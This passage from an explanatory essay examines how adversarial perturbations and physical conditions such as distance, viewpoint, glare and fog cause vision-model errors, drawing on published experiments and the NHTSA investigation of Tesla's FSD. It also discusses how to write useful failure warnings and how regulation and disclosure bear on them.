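Steps that average neighbouring pixels are especially damaging to a pixel-level perturbation. If a perturbation changes four adjacent pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8, and blur or distance merges them into one, the average change is zero, whereas a change of +8 to all four would remain +8. A perturbation that looks like static changes many neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so much of its effect cancels out. Large coloured circles would survive because they change most neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Brightening the whole image does less harm to the perturbation because it adds about the same amount to every pixel, which preserves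 the differences between them.

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured these effects on 1,000 digital images. They perturbed the images to fool Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, then applied one transformation at a time and counted how many errors disappeared. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the errors from two of their attacks and fewer than 20% from a third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% for attacks that take many small steps.

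A search for attacks can account for how a camera changes an image by averaging each attack's effect over many transformed versions of the image, as the search for feature-level patches does. Suppose pattern A raises the score of the wrong class by 1.0 on the original file but only by 0.1 after blurring, while pattern B raises it by 0.7 on the original and 0.6 after blurring. A search that uses only the original file would pick A, but averaging the two cases favors B (0.65 against 0.55), which is more likely to work through a camera.

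In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed adversarial patterns by averaging over photographs of real road signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. They also used computer-made variations, but thought these alone might miss some physical effects. Averaging makes a pattern robust only to conditions like those in the sample.

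### Printed perturbations photographed by phone

Kurakin and colleagues also tested perturbations that they had not adapted to the camera. They printed perturbed and unaltered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, automatically cropped the images from the photos and ran Inception v3 on them. They took the photos in normal indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page.

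They compared three attacks. The fast attack changes every pixel once, by the full amount allowed. The basic iterative attack takes many small steps. The least-likely-class attack also takes many small steps, but towards the class the network considers least likely for that image. Each row of the table comes from 102 randomly chosen images, minus a few the cropping software could not process. The error rates are 100% minus the accuracies in the paper.

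| Attack | Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Errors on perturbed files | Errors on photographs of perturbed images | Errors on photographs of unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 63.7% | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Fast | 4 | 66.7% | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 71.6% | 51.0% | 27.1% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 99.0% | 40.0% | 28.9% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 90.2% | 24.2% | 23.2% |

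At the larger size, the least-likely-class attack was the strongest on files but the weakest on photographs. It raised the error rate for photographs about 11 percentage points above the baseline in the last column, while the fast attack raised it about 43. At the smaller size, the least-likely-class attack added only 1 point, which is indistinguishable from no effect with so few images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps exploit subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily.

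Their own measure is the destruction rate, the share of successful perturbations that stop working once the image has passed through the camera. If $x'$ is the perturbed version of $x$, and $q$ stands for printing and photographing, the rate is

$$d = P\big(f(q(x')) = y \mid f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\big)$$

At the larger size, $d$ was 12.5% for the fast attack, 40.4% for the basic iterative attack and 72.2% for the least-likely-class attack. The formula requires the network to classify the unaltered file correctly, but not a photograph of that file, so the camera may have caused some of the errors that seem to have persisted through photographing.

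In a second experiment, Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the network classified correctly when unaltered and misclassified with at least 80% confidence when perturbed. These confident errors survived being photographed more often for the fast attack, where the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, but less often for the basic iterative attack, where it rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. High confidence on a digital image can come from an easily disrupted match between the perturbation and the exact pixels, so it is a poor guide to how the network will classify a photograph.

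### Road signs at different distances and angles

Eykholt and colleagues altered real objects instead of printing whole images. They put posters or stickers on road signs and photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (0 to 60 degrees). They tested angles above 15 degrees only from 10 feet or closer, and distances of 25 feet or more only from straight ahead.

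They counted a success only if the network classified the altered sign as the target class and correctly classified the unaltered sign from the same distance and angle. Unlike the destruction rate, this measure excludes errors that the viewpoint alone would have caused. The table gives the results for a stop sign altered to be misclassified as a speed-limit sign, tested on two small road-sign classifiers that the researchers built.

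| Alteration | Classifier | Successes from fixed positions | Share of video frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | First | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | First | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | First | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | Second | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

A rule for predicting how camera distance changes an alteration's effect has to specify both the object and the alteration. The graffiti-like stickers worked better from farther away, succeeding in 3 of 8 photographs taken from 10 feet or closer and in all 7 taken from greater distances. A sticker on a coffee mug worked less well with distance, as one would expect. Inception v3 classified the mug as a "cash machine" in all 8 photographs taken from up to 20 inches, but in only 2 of 6 taken from farther away.

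Results at individual positions are also unpredictable. The second classifier misclassified the sign as a speed-limit sign from 15 feet straight ahead, classified it as a stop sign from 15 feet at an angle of 15 degrees, and made the mistake again from 20 feet at the same angle. With only one result for each position, we can't tell whether the classifier is more reliable from 15 feet at 15 degrees or whether it would have misclassified another photograph taken from there.

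Predicting that the network would make an error was more reliable than predicting which error it would make. In the four photographs where it did not label the mug a "cash machine", it still chose a wrong label, such as "pitcher". It also misclassified an altered right-turn sign in all 15 photographs, choosing the target class in 11 and another wrong class in four.

For the video test, the researchers drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The network recognised the unaltered stop sign in every frame. The percentages for the altered signs come from very few drives, and neighbouring frames look alike, so fooling the network in 84.8% of frames does not mean fooling it on 84.8% of drives. The researchers expect a car to take a majority vote over the frames, in which case a success rate this high would probably make it misread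 the sign throughout the approach.

The researchers had also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the abstract stickers made the first classifier output the target class in 70% of cases and the second in 60%. They caused an error of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. A real system has to find the sign itself, so the lower figures for the target class are probably more realistic.

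### Printed feature-level patches

Casper and colleagues also tested printed copies of their disguised patches. They generated 100 patches, printed the 10 with the highest average target-class confidence on digital images, and photographed each one next to each of nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster, for a total of 90 photographs. ResNet-50 had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. With the patches, its confidence in the target class averaged 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. This was more than half of their average on digital images.

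The standard deviation is larger than the average, and confidence can't fall below zero, so the results can't cluster symmetrically around 0.312. Many photographs must have had much lower confidence and some much higher. For instance, if the confidence were about 0.64 in half of the photographs and zero in the rest, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly the published ones. A prediction of 0.312 for any photograph would then be wrong by about 0.3.

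The two figures also leave the number of clear successes wide open. Let $c$ be the confidence in one photograph. Because $c$ lies between 0 and 1, the share of photographs in which it exceeds one half must satisfy

$$2\,E[c^2] - E[c] \;\le\; P(c > 0.5) \;\le\; 3\,E[c] - 2\,E[c^2]$$

Here $E[c] = 0.312$ and $E[c^2] = 0.312^2 + 0.318^2 \approx 0.198$, so the target class had more than half of the confidence in between about 8% and 54% of the photographs, or 8 to 48 of the 90.

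The average is also less certain than 90 photographs would suggest because, as Casper and colleagues note, the results are not independent. If they were, the standard error would be $0.318/\sqrt{90}$, or about 0.03. If most of the variation came from differences between patches, the experiment would be closer to 10 observations than 90, and the standard error would be about 0.10. The average also applies only to the best 10 of 100 patches.

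The copy/paste explanation would predict that a real traffic light beside a real bee makes the network output "fly". The experiment doesn't test this because these patches came from an optimiser.

### 3DB: rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct test of explanations based on scene parameters. The tool renders 3D models of objects in many scenes and records how a vision model responds. The user supplies the objects and surroundings, then chooses which properties to vary, such as the object's orientation, the zoom, the background or the surface texture. A search policy, such as random sampling or a regular grid, determines which combinations to render. The software logs every scene with the model's prediction, so the user can compare error rates across any property or combination.

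Leclerc and colleagues used it to study ResNet-18, which was 69.8% accurate on ImageNet's validation images. Combining properties exposed errors that varying one at a time would have missed. For example, the network usually recognised an orange at twice the normal zoom, but not against one well-lit mountain background. When they gave objects the skin of an animal, such as a zebra or crocodile, accuracy fell by 90% to 95% on images the network had previously classified correctly.

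In their study of a coffee mug, the network did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. Most of the mugs in ImageNet's photographs contain coffee, so the researchers guessed that the network relied partly on the drink. From each viewpoint, they rendered the mug with different mixtures of coffee, water and milk. The network's prediction stayed the same for all mixtures in only 20.7% of the views. It was most likely to classify the object as a "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket". Only the liquid changed between these renderings, so it must have caused the shift.

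The project's blog post, also called *3DB*, describes testing two other findings on ImageNet's photographs. As with the rendered mugs, the network had trouble with real mugs when the handle was hidden or the picture was taken from a high angle.

To test whether individual failures recur in real photographs, the researchers built a detailed 3D model of a real studio room and collected eight objects with matching 3D models. They varied each object's pose, location and orientation in the virtual room. For each object, they chose five scenes that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then recreated all 80 scenes in the real room and photographed them with a phone, using an app that overlaid the rendered image on the camera's view to help align the object.

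The network's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases, or about 68 of the 80 scenes. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half of the chosen scenes were failures. According to Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop 3DB, the failures that also occurred in photographs included some caused by extreme viewpoints and poses. Agreement tended to be better for objects made of simple materials, such as the bowl and the sandal, than for metal objects, such as the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more accurate textures might close this gap.

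The 85% is not the share of failures that recurred, because it also counts successes that remained successes. If all 40 of the successes held, the 12 or so disagreements would all be failures that disappeared, and 70% of the failures would have recurred. If every failure recurred, 30% of the successes would have turned into errors. In either case, the error rate in the real room was 70 percentage points higher on scenes that the renderer marked as failures than on the others:

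$$P(\text{real error} \mid \text{rendered error}) - P(\text{real error} \mid \text{rendered success}) = 2 \times 0.85 - 1 = 0.70$$

This large difference comes from varying ordinary poses and positions instead of attaching an optimised pattern. The main limits are that the test covered one network and one room, and the paper does not describe the 10 scenes per object as a random sample. If the researchers favoured clear successes and clear failures, borderline scenes would agree less often.

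### When failures recur but error rates do not

An operational explanation predicts an error rate, and a renderer can get that rate wrong even if most of its failures recur. Suppose the network errs on 10% of all rendered scenes in a room. When someone rebuilds the scenes, 80% of these failures recur, but 10% of the scenes that the network got right in the renderer become errors. These figures are invented, but they would produce 85% agreement on a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures, as in the 3DB test. The error rate in the real room would be

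$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 17\%$$

The true rate is 1.7 times the predicted one, and more than half of the real errors occur in scenes the renderer marked as safe.

The network's accuracy on 3DB's renderings differs a good deal from its accuracy on photographs. On a plain white background and in an easy pose, it recognised the rendered bowl 17.5% of the time and the rendered baseball 100% of the time, compared with 84% and 66% for ImageNet's photographs of these classes. Part of the gap arises because each rendered class contained a single object, while ImageNet's photographs show many different bowls. A failure rule learned on one 3D bowl may therefore not apply to other bowls.

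In Hamdi and colleagues' photographs of a toy motorbike, the detector did worse from the viewpoints the search had predicted, but it failed on only 21% of the photographs from those viewpoints. That is about a quarter of the average failure rate in the renderings, though the comparison is rough because the average covers 12 classes.

Of the camera tests described here, the first experiment by Kurakin and colleagues comes closest to testing a misclassification rate, because they chose the images at random. For the fast attack at the larger perturbation size, the rate was 63.7% on files and 63.6% on photographs, so the file rate accurately forecast the photograph rate. The match is partly a coincidence, because the camera undid some errors and caused others. For the least-likely-class attack, a forecast based on files would have been 99%, but the actual rate on photographs was 40%.

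To test the failure rate stated in a rule, someone would have to photograph a random sample of scenes that match the rule and count the model's errors, then do the same for scenes that don't match. Leclerc and colleagues instead chose equal numbers of known successes and failures. This is a more efficient way to check whether a renderer is realistic, but it doesn't show how common the failures are.

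### Light and weather

The photographic evidence is weakest for weather and lighting, which drivers would probably ask about first. None of the camera tests above varied the weather or measured the effect of light on its own. Kurakin and colleagues worked in indoor light, and the lighting in the road-sign tests varied between indoors and outdoors but was not controlled. Leclerc and colleagues reproduced the lighting of a single room. They also simulated different times of day in 3DB, but to demonstrate the software rather than to measure errors. Kim and colleagues' rule about early morning at a spot where the sun rises ahead has been confirmed only on new images from the same video game.

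These conditions change an image in different ways, so a result for one says little about the others. A shadow darkens part of an object and adds an edge that doesn't belong to it. Glare drives pixels to their maximum value, and no later adjustment can recover the lost detail. Raindrops on the lens blur and bend parts of the picture, while a wet road adds reflections. The usual model of fog mixes an object's brightness in clear air, $J$, with the brightness of the fog, $A$:

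$$I = e^{-\beta d} J + \big(1 - e^{-\beta d}\big) A$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ measures how thick the fog is. With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. A failure rule for fog therefore needs to include both the thickness of the fog and the distance, because a rule based only on "fog" would group nearly normal cases with ones in which the object has almost vanished.

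A researcher could isolate the effect of fog by photographing a stationary object with a fixed camera at the same time of day, once in fog and once in clear air. Rendering is easier, since the software can add fog without changing anything else.

Leinberger (2026) takes the second approach in a master's thesis, using rendered images that separate the effects of viewpoint, material, illumination, background and fog. The thesis compares older networks such as ResNet-50 with DINOv2 and DINOv3, newer networks that learn from images without labels. Performance dropped significantly from natural to synthetic images, drastically for standard networks like ResNet-50 and much less for the DINO models. A foggy rendering therefore has to be compared with a clear rendering, because comparing it with a clear photograph would attribute errors caused by the rendering to the fog.

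The DINO models did share the others' weakness at recognising objects from directly above. Hamdi and colleagues found that high views of an object's front or rear tended to fool a detector, and the 3DB project found lower accuracy on real photographs of mugs taken from high angles. Because these three results cover different models and objects, a high viewpoint is a better candidate for a general failure rule than any of the weather conditions. It is also much easier to test, since anyone with a phone can photograph the same object from the side and from above.

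## Telling users which physical conditions matter

A failure rule can protect people only if they can recognise the condition and act on it. Rules from a simulator are seldom in that form. A usable rule must name a condition the user can observe, give the error rate inside and outside that condition, identify the model and images used to measure those rates, and recommend an action.

### From simulator variables to a warning

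Kim and colleagues extracted a rule from rendered scenes of a car standing on a traffic island. When the rule's three conditions held, the detector's error rate was 87.2%, compared with 34.7% over all the scenes. Drivers couldn't apply the rule as written, because one condition is a coordinate on the Grand Theft Auto V map and another is a car that exists only in the game. The table lists possible replacements for these conditions, and for two from the rule about a road that faces the sunrise.

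| Condition in the rule | What a user could observe | What the replacement assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Map x-coordinate at most −200.76 | The other car is close | The coordinate mattered only because the camera stood in one place |
| Distance at most 8.84 m | The car is less than two car lengths away | The user's camera has a similar lens and resolution |
| The car is a Pranger | The car is a large SUV with park-ranger markings | The body or the markings cause the errors, not a quirk of the 3D model |
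| Before 8:00 | The sun is low and straight ahead | Glare causes the errors |
| "Neutral" weather | Nothing | The setting has no obvious real counterpart |

Each replacement is a new hypothesis that needs its own test. The one about the Pranger is easy to test because the game's list of cars also includes the Granger, a civilian version of the same vehicle. If both cars cause equally many errors, the markings don't matter. The distance threshold also needs a test, because the errors may depend on the car's size in the picture. If they do, doubling the lens's focal length would double the threshold in metres, since a car 22 metres away would look as large as one 11 metres away did with the original lens.

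The next step is to state the error rates on both sides of the condition. Kim and colleagues give the rate over all scenes but not the rate outside the rule. If about 2% of scenes match, which is roughly what the range of distances and the number of car models imply, the rate outside is

$$\frac{0.347 - 0.02 \times 0.872}{0.98} \approx 34\%$$

The detector therefore also fails on a third of the scenes that don't match.

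A warning about distance alone would be more useful. In the same scenario, the error rate was 10.6% when the other car was more than 11 metres away. Distances ranged from 5 to 20 metres, so with an even spread, 60% of the scenes were beyond 11 metres, and the error rate on closer cars must have been about

$$\frac{0.347 - 0.6 \times 0.106}{0.4} \approx 71\%$$

This is less dramatic than 87.2%, but the condition matches 40% of scenes and covers about 82% of the errors, whereas the original rule probably covers less than 5%. The estimate is rough. If only half of the scenes were beyond 11 metres, the rate for closer cars would be 59%, so someone should measure it before printing it. With that reservation, the warning might read:

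> In daylight, this detector gets about 7 scenes in 10 wrong when another car stands on a traffic island less than 11 metres ahead, and about 1 in 10 wrong when the car is 11 to 20 metres away. Some of these errors may be extra boxes rather than missed cars. The figures come from one detector, tested on video game images with the camera in one place. They are a reason not to rely on this camera alone at short range.

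The last sentence is useful only to some readers. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a driver has no time to act on it. An engineer could act on it by adding a short-range sensor, or by making the software remember a car that it detected at 15 metres. The operator of a slow delivery robot could tell it to stop. People also judge distances badly, so a warning for them might give the distance as "less than three car lengths". That wider condition would include some easier scenes, so its error rate would need measuring again.

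### The same rule in two places

The right advice also depends on how often the condition occurs. Suppose that thick fog appears in a share $q$ of the images a camera takes, and that the model errs on a share $a$ of the foggy images and a share $b$ of the rest. Then

$$\text{total error} = qa + (1 - q)b, \qquad \text{share of errors covered} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1 - q)b}$$

The share covered is the recall of the failure rule, applied to the images that this user meets. With $a$ = 80% and $b$ = 3%, here is how a town with little fog compares with one where fog is ten times as common:

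| | Fog in 2% of images | Fog in 20% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in fog, per 1,000 images | 16 | 160 |
| Errors outside fog, per 1,000 images | 29.4 | 24 |
| Total error rate | 4.54% | 18.4% |
| Share of errors the warning covers | 35% | 87% |

In the first town, switching the system off in fog removes about a third of the errors and reduces its use by only 2%. Nearly two-thirds of the errors occur in clear air, so users still have to check the system's answers there. In the second town, switching it off in fog removes most of the errors but reduces its use by a fifth. An operator who can't accept that reduction would need another sensor or a better model. More than half of the errors occur in fog when more than about 3.6% of images are foggy.

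A true warning can even make things worse. Suppose that users normally notice half of all errors. After reading the warning, they check carefully in fog and notice every error there, but they relax in clear air and notice only a fifth of the errors. In the first town, the number of unnoticed errors rises slightly, from 22.7 to 23.5 per 1,000 images. In the second, it falls from 92 to about 19. (These figures are invented.)

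A manufacturer can therefore print $a$ and $b$ and let each operator supply $q$, since no single figure for how much a warning covers would be right for every operator. This still assumes that the two error rates are the same everywhere, and a town with more fog may well have thicker fog, which would raise $a$.

### What laws and standards ask for

Existing rules call for manufacturers to describe the conditions that matter, but are less specific about error rates. In road-vehicle automation, the conditions in which a system is designed to work are called its operational design domain. SAE J3016, a widely used industry taxonomy of driving automation, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day in this domain. A failure rule can help an engineer set those limits. However, the domain describes what the designers intended, not how often the system errs, and a limit such as "not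 for use in fog" doesn't specify how thick the fog has to be.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but is blinded by the sun. It requires manufacturers to identify triggering conditions, meaning conditions in the scene that cause the system to react hazardously, and to assess the risk from each. Manufacturers must also reduce the number of undiscovered hazardous scenarios. Adversarial search suits that purpose well because it looks for failures that testers didn't think of. But the standard leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer, and its requirements concern the engineering process more than what a driver reads.

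The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring an operational explanation. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the expected level of accuracy and robustness, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and explicitly includes adversarial examples.

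Neither article requires a manufacturer to run an adversarial search or specifies how to test, though a manufacturer would struggle to show that its defences work without attacking its own model. The wording of Article 13 also gives manufacturers a reason to search less, because they will then know of fewer circumstances to disclose. The word "foreseeable" limits this incentive, since a manufacturer could hardly claim that problems with glare were unforeseeable.

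These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain listed areas, including biometrics and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The original date for the listed areas was 2 August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

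The duties don't cover every camera system either. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that AI in products under the EU's Machinery Regulation is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 also left road vehicles mainly to the separate law on vehicle approval. Article 13 may therefore help a hospital that uses software to read chest X-rays more than it helps a car driver.

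### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a person supervises. Four crashes had occurred while FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras to monitor the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. In effect, this software has to recognise a failure condition while the car is driving in it.

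By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD software in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, according to its report *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had started work on an update in June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

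On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA added six recent incidents to it. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis and listed no recall from it.

Nine crashes show that failures happen in glare, fog and dust, but they don't give an error rate. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many trips FSD has made in such conditions without a crash, and the agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In July 2026 it asked for much of the missing information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with answers due on 12 August, includes requests for:

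- the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the time between a condition coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert
- the number of correct alerts, false alarms and misses by the software that detects poor visibility

Together, the answers would describe a failure condition far better than the word "fog" does. The agency also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so the mileage data alone would not be enough to compare crash rates in fog and clear air.

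Drivers had much less information. Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance". The list ends in "etc." and doesn't mention dust. Tesla adds that it lists only a fraction of the possible difficult situations, and that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions appear normal.

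Drivers can observe most of these conditions, but the page gives no error rates or test descriptions, and its advice for every condition is to stay attentive. "Low light" applies every night, so the warning covers a large share of many drivers' trips and gives them no way to choose between those trips. In its letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility more narrowly, counting only what the car can't clear for itself, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness.

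The car can also display the alert "Camera blocked or blinded". Tesla's *Troubleshooting Alerts* lists possible causes, including fog, bright sunlight and dirt on the camera, and advises drivers to clean the camera or wait for its visibility to return. Neither action helps a driver heading towards a stopped car in glare.

Tesla's public statements conflicted with the manual's warning. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla itself wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who had seen these posts could reasonably have taken the warning for legal caution.

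An in-car alert avoids this problem only if it arrives in time. In the example of the low-fog town, the warning covered 35% of the errors. If the car detects fog early enough in only half of those cases, the alert covers about 18%. Making the software more sensitive would raise this share but also produce more false alarms, which could lead drivers to ignore the alert. The agency has asked Tesla about a related trade-off, namely whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility also caused the system to miss more real hazards.

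### Whether people act on stated conditions

Some experiments suggest that people can use a well-made description of failures. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants how an AI system performed on particular groups of examples. The 225 participants worked on fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve the combined accuracy of the person and the system, because people noticed more of the system's errors and relied on it more where it did well. Greater reliance helps only if the system is reliable outside the stated conditions. Participants also made their decisions at a screen, whereas a driver in sudden glare may have a second or two to react.

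In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested descriptions closer to those in a car manual. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front, and its sensors fail in certain situations. The researchers gave 51 people a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of the system, then had them drive the same simulator route three times. Trust grew steadily among people with the correct description. Among those whose description left out problems, trust fell as they encountered the problems, and it did not recover. People also tended to forget limitations they had read about but never experienced.

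The loss of trust suggests that people treat an incomplete list as complete, at least until something goes wrong. That is a poor way to learn about a failure that could kill someone. The forgetting is a problem even with a complete list, because drivers are least likely to remember the rarest conditions. That is a good reason to warn them when a condition arises. However, the study measured beliefs and attitudes, not crashes, and it didn't test warnings about cameras.

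Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add safeguards, including more prominent visual alerts, to Autopilot, an older system separate from FSD. Four months later, Digital Trends reports, the regulator began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes that occurred after the update. Those crashes show that the alerts didn't always work, but not how many crashes would have happened without the alerts.

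An alert's colour and sound may also matter. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked for any research Tesla has on whether customers understand what the system can and can't do in poor visibility.

Researchers could test a failure rule directly by dividing users at random into three groups. The first would get no warning, the second would get the condition and the error rate inside it, and the third would also get the error rate outside it. The researchers would then count how many errors each group noticed inside and outside the condition. Counting only the errors inside would miss the false confidence that made the warning harmful in the town with little fog. If telling people the error rate outside the condition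 keeps them alert, every warning should include it.

### Whether publishing conditions helps attackers

One objection to publishing a list of failure conditions is that attackers could use it to decide when and how to strike. The objection has some force even for weather and lighting, because an attacker who can't create fog can still wait for low sun, choose a road that faces it, or point a bright lamp at a camera.

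The list helps attackers less if they could have found the condition anyway. Someone with a copy of the model can run the same kinds of searches as researchers, and someone without one can often search on a similar model, since many attacks transfer at least partly. Ordinary users can't do this. Keeping a glare problem secret would therefore delay an attacker somewhat but leave every driver heading west at sunset unaware of it. If publishing the condition prevented 30 crashes a year, secrecy would be better only if attackers used it to cause more than 30.

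The exact design of the stickers that made classifiers read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is valuable to an attacker but nearly useless to a driver, who can't inspect every sign. Security researchers often handle such cases through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the manufacturer and publish the details after a fix or a deadline. For a vision model, they could give the manufacturer the full pattern and tell the public only that altered signs can cause misreadings and how often this happens. The deadline may need to be longer than for ordinary software, because retraining a model takes time and can introduce new weaknesses.

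The Tesla investigation already separates public from confidential information in a similar way. The company can submit one version of its answers with business secrets and a redacted version for the public. Those rules protect trade secrets, but a regulator could use the same arrangement for attack patterns. NHTSA has published the conditions that drivers most need to know about: glare, fog and airborne dust.
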